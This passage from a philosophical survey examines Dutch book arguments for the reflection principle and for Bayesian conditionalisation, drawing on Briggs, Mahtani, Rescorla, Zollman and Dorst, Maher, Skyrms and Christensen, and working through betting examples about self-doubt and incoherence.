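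P0(E|Q) = q − δ.

In Briggs's version of the Persi example, you think there is a 90% chance that Persi knows how the coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess and be right half the time. If he reports heads, your evidence supports a credence of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 in heads, but your credence will be 1. So δ is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will be certain of it, should be 0.95.

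Dividing the evidence more finely does not change the average error. Suppose Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing, but you will not take this into account. In 90% of the cases where he convinces you of heads, he speaks slowly and your certainty is justified. In the other 10%, he speaks quickly and your credence is too high by 0.5. Your credence is therefore still too high by 0.05 on average.

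If the drinker will learn nothing in the bar that is relevant to her driving, her credence in an accident, given that she will later put it at one in a million, remains 0.01. Her δ is therefore 0.000001 − 0.01 = −0.009999. For the agent who misread one barometer in ten, δ was 0.07, the difference between her planned credence of 0.9 and her conditional credence of 0.83.

Distorted Reflection follows from the rules of probability, whatever the agent expects of herself. Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes's theorem, which also expresses a hard-to-calculate quantity in terms of easier ones. Distorted Reflection implies that someone who is nearly certain to conditionalise should come close to satisfying reflection. But δ can also be zero because errors cancel out. Green and Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe" who thinks he is as likely to overestimate the force of his evidence as to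 underestimate it, and so satisfies reflection without being certain that he will always judge correctly. Briggs regards Joe's satisfying reflection as a lucky coincidence rather than a sign that he trusts his judgement.

If we replace reflection with Distorted Reflection in the original derivation, the barometer line becomes P0(E|D) = P0(E|Q) = q − δ. This equals q only if δ is zero, and with a one-to-one match, δ is just the difference between q and P0(E|D). The weaker principle avoids the counterexamples, but it no longer supports the step to conditionalisation.

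### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs tries to show that the suspicion about the betting argument for reflection doesn't extend to the one for conditionalisation, by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both A and not A is incoherent, since her beliefs cannot all be true. If she instead believes *that she believes* both A and not A, she is self-doubting, because she may be mistaken about herself but what she believes could be true.

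Briggs applies this distinction to bets with a suppositional test. We take the bets that the agent's actual credences lead her to make and ask how they would turn out in other possible situations, including ones where she would have had different credences and made different bets. She is incoherent if the bets lose money in every possible situation, whereas the Dutch book reveals self-doubt if they lose money only in the situations where she would make them.

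The bettor who violated reflection about the grey gelding paid 75 cents on Thursday for a ticket conditional on her Saturday price being $0.60, and 3 cents for a side ticket worth 7.5 cents on the same condition. Suppose her Saturday price is actually something else, so she makes no third trade and loses 3 cents. If her Saturday price were $0.60 and the gelding won, the same two bets, with no third trade, would gain her 25 cents on the conditional ticket and 4.5 cents on the side ticket, for a total of 29.5 cents. Since these bets do not lose in every situation, she is only self-doubting by Briggs's test.

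The test gives a different result for the agent who priced rain given a high reading at 30 cents but would adopt a credence of 0.2 after seeing one. If the barometer does not read high, she gets a refund on the conditional ticket and loses 2.5 cents on the side ticket. The two bets would have made money if the reading had been high and the afternoon wet. But Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that she cannot be mistaken about her evidence, and excludes every situation in which that evidence is false. She has learned that the reading was not high, so she loses 2.5 cents in every remaining situation, which makes violating conditionalisation incoherent by this test.

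Mahtani objects that the result depends on what counts as evidence. People often know their own credences. If the gelding's backer knows on Saturday that her price is not $0.60, that knowledge is part of her evidence, and we must exclude the situation in which she made 29.5 cents. Her bets then lose money in every remaining situation, so she counts as incoherent.

Yet self-knowledge should not make such a difference. Suppose someone suspects that she will forget she ate spaghetti tonight. Suppose also that somebody will later offer her a bet on what she ate, and her answer will reveal her credence to her. If she would be self-doubting but not incoherent without the offer, it is hard to see how the offer could make her incoherent.

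According to Mahtani, Briggs replied in correspondence by accepting that this person is incoherent. On this reply, a coherent agent must know for certain that she will conditionalise, and doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani thinks this sets the bar too high. Someone watching a game of chess might hear from a reliable expert that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She could work out from the rules which player it is. If she does this quickly and gets the right answer, she may be confident but not quite certain that she has reasoned correctly, and allowing for a mistake doesn't by itself make her incoherent.

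The reply also undermines the purpose of the test. Briggs wanted to distinguish people who fail to conditionalise from people who only suspect that they might, but the reply implies that some of the second group are incoherent too. Mahtani concludes that the Dutch books against violations of conditionalisation and of reflection either both succeed or both fail. The objection seems to succeed against this test, though a different test might still distinguish the two Dutch books.

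In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a stricter test for incoherence, modelled on the definition of logical inconsistency. By this test, an agent counts as incoherent exactly when her credences make some collection of bets look fair to her even though it would lose money however we interpreted the claims involved. The Dutch books for the ordinary rules of probability pass this test, but the one for reflection fails. Mahtani leaves open whether any Dutch book for conditionalisation passes.

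## Whether the loss is certain, and what it would show

Briggs and Mahtani disagree about what a Dutch book shows about the agent who falls into it, but both assume that the bookmaker can carry out his trades and that the agent will agree to them. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

### A bookmaker who misjudges her price

In van Fraassen's Dutch book, the bookmaker has to trade on Saturday if and only if Q is true. Rescorla objects that the bookmaker can rely on doing this only if he is never wrong about the agent's credence, and people often misjudge what others think.

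Rescorla considers an agent whose Thursday price for the conditional ticket is too low. Let s be that price, so s = P0(E|Q), and let r be the Saturday credence that Q attributes to her, which earlier formulas called q. In one version of the gelding example, s was 0.45, r was 0.60 and P0(Q) was 0.4. On Thursday she sells the conditional ticket for 45 cents and pays 6 cents for a side ticket worth 15 cents if Q is true. (This is the larger side ticket, which makes her loss 6 cents in every case if the book goes to plan.) Q turns out to be true, so the bookmaker should now sell her a plain ticket for 60 cents. But he thinks her price is something else and makes no offer. If the gelding loses, she keeps the 45 cents and makes 9 cents on the side ticket, a gain of 54 cents. In general, she gains

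s + (r − s)(1 − P0(Q)).

If she prices the conditional ticket at 75 cents, she buys it instead of selling it, so the same mistake benefits her when the gelding wins. She then gains (1 − s) + (s − r)(1 − P0(Q)), which is 25 + 9 = 34 cents.

| What happens | The bookmaker knows whether Q is true | He misses that Q is true |
|---|---|---|
| Q is true and the gelding wins | −6 cents | +34 cents |
| Q is true and the gelding loses | −6 cents | −66 cents |
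| Q is false | −6 cents | does not arise |

To settle the Thursday tickets, someone must find out whether Q was true. But that can happen after the race, when the bookmaker can no longer make the trade he missed.

A defender of the Dutch book can answer that the agent surely knows her own credence on Saturday, and that it is fair to let the bookmaker know what she knows. Rescorla denies that she always knows it. A defence lawyer who is almost sure of a client's guilt may persuade himself that he thinks it unlikely, and hardly anyone can tell a credence of exactly 0.6 from one slightly lower.

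Some philosophers think that mistakes about one's own credences are incoherent. In 1973 Uchii considered someone who is certain that her credence in E is 0.6 when it is 0.5. She will accept a bet that wins her $1 if her credence is 0.6 and loses her $1 if it is not, and she will lose. Rescorla, following Sherrilyn Roush, replies that Uchii treats the fact the bet is about as already settled. If a coin has landed tails and you have not seen it, an even bet on heads will lose you money, but it is not a sure loss. This reply seems right, because the agent loses through not knowing a fact, and it makes little difference that the fact is about her.

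### Conditionalising without reflection

The Dutch book against people who depart from conditionalisation survives this objection. In Rescorla's improved version, the bookmaker does not have to find out what the agent has come to believe, because he makes the same offer on Saturday regardless.

Rescorla's converse result is that an agent who conditionalises on whatever she becomes certain of is safe from such a Dutch book. This remains true when she has credences about her own future credences, so she is safe even if she violates reflection, whereas an agent who updates in any other way faces a sure loss.

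This result is possible because Rescorla's agent can become certain of something false. An agent who is certain that she will condition on true evidence automatically satisfies reflection. Suppose the gelding's backer, whose credence in a win given Q is 0.75, becomes certain of Q and conditionalises on it. Her credence in a win is then 0.75, so Q is false and she is wrong about her own credence. The bookmaker, who is also certain of Q, offers her 60 cents for a plain ticket. She thinks the ticket is worth 75 cents and refuses, so the third trade never takes place and her Thursday tickets have a chance of making money.

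Rescorla concedes that this is a strange way to learn, but the theorem also covers ordinary evidence, such as barometer readings, where its verdict is more debatable. Take the agent who conditionalises but misreads one barometer in ten, so that her Thursday credence in rain is only 0.83 given that she will adopt 0.9. Suppose the bookmaker will misread the barometer whenever she does, and knows how she responds to each reading. On Thursday he buys a ticket on rain given Q from her for 83 cents and sells her, for 3.5 cents, a side ticket that pays 7 cents if Q is true. If they both become certain of a low reading, he sells her a plain ticket on rain for 90 cents. She loses 3.5 cents whatever happens, and he doesn't need direct access to her credences.

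Rescorla still classes this agent as safe, because his definition of a sure loss requires her to lose in some further outcomes too. In one of these, her credence in rain is 0.9 although she and the bookmaker are both certain of a high reading. The bookmaker then makes no offer on Saturday, and she profits if the day is dry. Rescorla includes such outcomes because a person may not know on Thursday how she will react to evidence, and may not know on Saturday what her credence is.

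The disagreement is therefore about which outcomes count. Rescorla thinks a loss must be guaranteed from the agent's own point of view. Someone who doubts that the morning star is the evening star might bet against it at long odds. She is bound to lose, since they are necessarily the same planet, but from her point of view she could win. Similarly, even if an agent will in fact be right about her credences on Saturday, the book does not give her a sure loss as long as she recognises that she might be wrong. Rescorla grants, for the sake of argument, that the book might work against someone for whom no such error is possible, but thinks nobody is like that.

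In Fuchs and Schack's derivation, the agent is certain how she will respond to each reading. Their standard requires only that she be sure on Thursday of a loss, so the additional outcomes do not matter, because she gives them zero credence. (Rescorla suggests that an outcome may remain possible for someone who gives it zero credence.) The objection therefore shows that their proof applies to an agent who is unusually confident in her self-knowledge, not that it contains an error.

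This affects any betting argument that derives conditionalisation from reflection. To enforce reflection on the agent with the three-reading barometer, the bookmaker must know on Saturday whether her credence in rain is 0.9. If he finds out by examining her, the argument must assume that he has access to her mind, which the direct argument for conditionalisation does not assume. If he reads the barometer and infers her credence from what he knows of her responses, he uses the same information as in the direct argument, and reflection is no longer needed.

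Van Fraassen's forecaster argument for reflection avoids the problem of access because it involves no bookmaker. But extending it to conditional tickets required the agent to know her own credence on Saturday, so Rescorla's doubts about self-knowledge apply to the extension too.

Rescorla leaves open whether the betting argument for conditionalisation succeeds. Gallow showed that a person who conditions on overlapping evidence can face a sure loss, so the contrast with reflection holds only when the evidence forms a partition.

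### Three ways of arranging the bets

Van Fraassen defended reflection in a 2023 reply to Rescorla, partly with an argument that resembles Moore's puzzle about rain. If people could be ignorant of their own credences, someone might say that a proposition is 40% likely and add that she has no idea how likely she thinks it is, which sounds absurd. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, reply that this sounds absurd only if we assume the speaker knows that her first remark accurately reports her credence. It isn't odd to say that you would guess 40%, but that your real opinion might be nearer 30% or 50%.

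Their paper explains why the two sides disagree. They consider an agent whose credence in heads is 0.5 before a coin toss. She will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads, but will learn nothing and keep her credence of 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which violates the expectation form of reflection.

After tails, she should be able to reason that if the coin had landed heads, she would be certain of it, so it must have landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who fail to do this. The unaware agent still knows that heads would have made her certain, but she does not know that she is uncertain. The unstable agent knows that she is uncertain, but she is no longer convinced that heads would have made her certain. She now thinks the coin may have landed heads without her noticing, which she had previously ruled out.

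In the first betting arrangement, the agent posts prices and the bookmaker may buy or sell at them. Before the toss, he buys a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents. If she later posts a price of $1 for heads, he does nothing and she pays him $1 on the ticket, for a net loss of 50 cents. If she posts 50 cents, he knows the coin landed tails and sells her two worthless tickets on heads for 50 cents each, so she again loses 50 cents overall.

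The unaware agent can avoid the loss by noticing that she is about to post 50 cents, inferring that the coin landed tails, and posting zero instead. But then the credences she acts on satisfy reflection, so her violation is gone by the time it could affect her bets. If she does not make the inference, the bookmaker takes her money.

In the second arrangement, the bookmaker proposes each trade and she accepts any she considers fair or better. He buys ten tickets on heads from her for $5 before the toss, and afterwards offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, the coin has landed heads, and she owes him $9 on the other nine tickets, for a total loss of $4.99. If she refuses, it has landed tails, and he sells her twenty worthless tickets for $10, for a total loss of $5. As before, the unaware agent can protect herself by learning from her own refusal, which also ends her violation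 of reflection.

In the third arrangement, the bookmaker must fix all his offers in advance, so he cannot react to the agent's prices or answers. The unstable agent still loses. The table shows one pair of bets she would accept.

| What happens | Bet before the toss | Bet after the toss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is certain of it | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |
| Heads, and she is still unsure | −$100 | +$7 | −$93 |
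| Tails | +$2 | −$3 | −$1 |

Before the toss she gives the middle row zero credence, so the first bet has an expected gain of 50 cents. If she is unsure afterwards, she thinks the middle and bottom rows equally likely, so the second bet has an expected gain of $2.

No set of fixed offers can guarantee a loss for the unaware agent. After heads, she will be certain and correct, and after tails her credence will be the same as it is now. She therefore expects to do at least as well in any decision by using her later credences as by using her present ones. Zollman and Dorst point out that she could satisfy reflection by ignoring the result and staying at 0.5 even after heads, but this would only leave her less well informed. If she cannot learn from her own behaviour, violating reflection may be the better of her two options.

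They do not decide which arrangement gives the right standard of coherence. They consider it crucial that the agent knows she will act reliably on her credences. If she knows this, she can discover her credence by acting. An unaware agent can go on violating reflection only if something makes her actions an unreliable guide to her credences. For example, random noise in her decisions might lead her to accept an even bet on a proposition that she thinks only 40% likely. But the same noise could also make the loss uncertain for someone whose credences are plainly incoherent. A person with a credence of 0.75 in both heads and tails would lose on average, but she might refuse one of the two tickets by chance.

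Fuchs and Schack treat a credence as a price at which the agent would trade. On that view, the first arrangement is natural, because the bookmaker can ask her for a price on Saturday. Rescorla's objection is much stronger if a credence is a state of mind that her prices reveal imperfectly. The betting argument for reflection is therefore strongest on the view that identifies credences with betting behaviour, but that view makes it harder to explain why losing bets should show a fault in someone's beliefs.

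### Refusing the first bet

Even if the bookmaker never makes a mistake, an agent who sees his plan may decline to bet. Maher thinks this defeats the Dutch book argument for reflection. On Thursday the gelding's backer knows that if she buys the conditional ticket for 75 cents and the side ticket for 6, she is certain to lose 6 cents. She expects to lose nothing if she buys neither, so she should buy neither.

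Maher sees no conflict between this refusal and her credences. If you think rain 50% likely, you might still turn down an even bet on it because you would owe tax on your winnings and could not deduct your losses. After tax, the odds are no longer even. The trade she expects to make on Saturday affects the Thursday tickets in the same way.

Maher argues that a rational person can expect to make a choice she now considers bad, because she can expect somebody to drug her. Anyone who denies this also assumes what the Dutch book argument was supposed to prove, since reflection requires a rational person to trust her later judgement.

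Skyrms replied in 1993 that Maher assumes without justification that the bookmaker will go home if the agent refuses. The bookmaker's strategy is to return on Saturday either way. Skyrms worked this out for agents who do not conditionalise, but the calculation also applies to the gelding's backer. If her price on Saturday is $0.60, the bookmaker will offer her that much for a plain ticket, and she will accept because she will then think it fair. The table shows her results if she refuses the Thursday tickets.

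| What happens | She buys the Thursday tickets | She refuses, and he goes home | She refuses, and he returns on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q is true and the gelding wins | −6 cents | 0 | −40 cents |
| Q is true and the gelding loses | −6 cents | 0 | +60 cents |
| Q is false | −6 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Expected result by her Thursday credences | −6 cents | 0 | −6 cents |

Her Thursday credences are 0.3 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, so the expected result in the last column is −0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = −6 cents. Refusing therefore has the same expected loss as accepting, but refusing might make her money.

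The bookmaker can break the tie by paying her a small premium on each trade. If the premium is half a cent, she expects to lose 4.8 cents by accepting and 5.8 cents by refusing. So she will accept, knowing that she is then certain to lose money: 4.5 cents if Q is true and 5 cents if it is false.

Isaac Levi asked whether it would be rational for the bookmaker to return after she refuses. Skyrms shows that it can be. In the gelding example, suppose the bookmaker starts with the agent's credences and conditionalises on Q. On Saturday he will value the ticket at 75 cents, so he expects to gain 15 cents by buying it for 60. His threat to return is credible, at least if he can tell that Q is true.

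The Thursday tickets are fair by her Thursday credences, so they cost her nothing on average unless the Saturday sale follows. If the bookmaker will return with probability a after she accepts and b after she refuses, her expected loss, leaving premiums aside, is 6a cents if she accepts and 6b cents if she refuses. Refusing helps her only if it makes him less likely to return. Maher's objection therefore works if the bookmaker gives up when refused, but not if he will come back regardless. Skyrms also notes that the original theorem doesn't allow her to refuse, because it is about an agent who posts her prices and honours them.

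Skyrms's answer supports conditionalisation better than it supports reflection. In Skyrms's model, the agent first chooses a rule for updating. Her expected loss is zero if she chooses conditionalisation and positive if she chooses any other rule, so she has a reason to choose conditionalisation. The gelding's backer knows that race days make her gloomy, but she has not chosen to be gloomy. She would be wise to leave her money at home on Saturday, but it does not follow that her Thursday opinion of the horse is wrong. Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality does not always require coherence, and that people have to weigh the drawbacks of achieving it against the benefits.

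### What a sure loss would reveal

For Lewis, a Dutch book matters because a person who is open to one has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. His argument does not depend on the danger of losing money, since few bookmakers set out to exploit such people, and anyone who sees one coming can refuse to deal with him.

This is clearly true when someone puts two prices on one contract at the same time. It is also plausible when an agent on Thursday endorses a plan to trade at 60 cents after rain but prices the equivalent conditional ticket at 75. But on Thursday the gelding's gloomy backer has only one opinion of the ticket's worth given Q, 75 cents, and predicts that she will come to have another. Predicting that opinion doesn't mean she already holds it, just as she wouldn't hold her neighbour's opinion by predicting that he would value the ticket at 60 cents.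 Lewis's diagnosis therefore supports the direct argument for conditionalisation, when that argument concerns plans the agent endorses, but not the Dutch book for reflection.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, tries to explain what is wrong with incoherent beliefs without defining belief in terms of betting. Many defenders of Dutch book arguments take the fault to be an inconsistency in the agent's preferences between bets. Christensen finds this unsatisfying because we could imagine people who had beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of "P" than of "P or Q", there would still be something wrong with that person's beliefs.

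On his own account, a credence of 2/3 *sanctions* a bet at odds of two to one, meaning it justifies regarding the bet as fair, other things being equal. It does not oblige anyone to stake $200 against $100, because a person may dislike risk or be unable to afford the loss. A set of odds is defective if someone could work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use it to inflict a sure loss. If a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, the beliefs are defective too.

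The phrase "a single set of beliefs" matters when the bets are made on different days. The backer's Thursday beliefs justify paying 75 cents for the conditional ticket, and her Saturday beliefs justify selling the plain one for 60, but no single set of beliefs justifies both trades. On Thursday she predicts that she may be willing to sell at 60 cents, but she can predict the sale without regarding it as fair. In this respect she resembles Christensen's couple with the joint account. A plan to depart from conditionalisation is a harder case, because the agent already has the plan on Thursday, but it is not obviously a belief. To apply Christensen's account to it, we would have to require the agent's present beliefs to justify her planned prices too.

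In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a test for incoherence on which the bets must lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. This treats incoherence like a logical contradiction. "All pencils are fish" is false but not contradictory, because it would be true if we reinterpreted its words to mean that all cats are mammals. To apply this to credences, Mahtani imagines a bookmaker who has a list of the agent's sentences and her credence in each, but does not know what words such as "whale" mean.

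The bookie can still take money from someone with a credence of 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation, because exactly one of the two tickets will pay whatever the words mean. Charlotte's case is different. Her credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, but she is only 80% confident that this is her credence. She will therefore sell a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if her credence is 0.75, and she will lose 20 cents. But if "credence" meant half of what it actually means, the sentence on the ticket would be false and she would keep the 80 cents. Mahtani concludes that Charlotte is only imperfectly informed about herself, not incoherent.

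The book against the gelding's backer fails in a similar way. Suppose her Saturday price is $0.60, but we reinterpret the sentence that expresses Q so that it is false. The bookmaker sees her price and buys a plain ticket from her for 60 cents. But under this interpretation she gets a refund on the conditional ticket and loses only the 6 cents she paid for the side ticket. If the gelding loses, she is 54 cents better off.

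Rescorla accepts Mahtani's conclusion about reflection but rejects this argument for it. People bet on propositions, or on sentences with a fixed meaning, and until we know the meaning we cannot say what a bet pays. If we change what the sentence means, we are considering a different bet, and we learn nothing from its result about the bet the agent made. This seems correct as an account of betting. We also don't need reinterpretation in Charlotte's case. Rescorla's answer to Uchii leads to the same verdict, because the bet is about her credence and we have to consider outcomes in which that credence is different.

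Mahtani's test still has some appeal for anyone who thinks a Dutch book should reveal a fault of logic. Mahtani left open whether any book for conditionalisation would pass it, but Rescorla's improved book seems to. The agent in that example lost 8 cents whether D and E were true or false, and whichever item of evidence she became certain of. Her loss therefore does not depend on what the sentences for D and E mean, as long as they mean the same on both days. But the bookmaker needs to know on Thursday how she plans to respond to D, which he could not learn from a list of her present credences.
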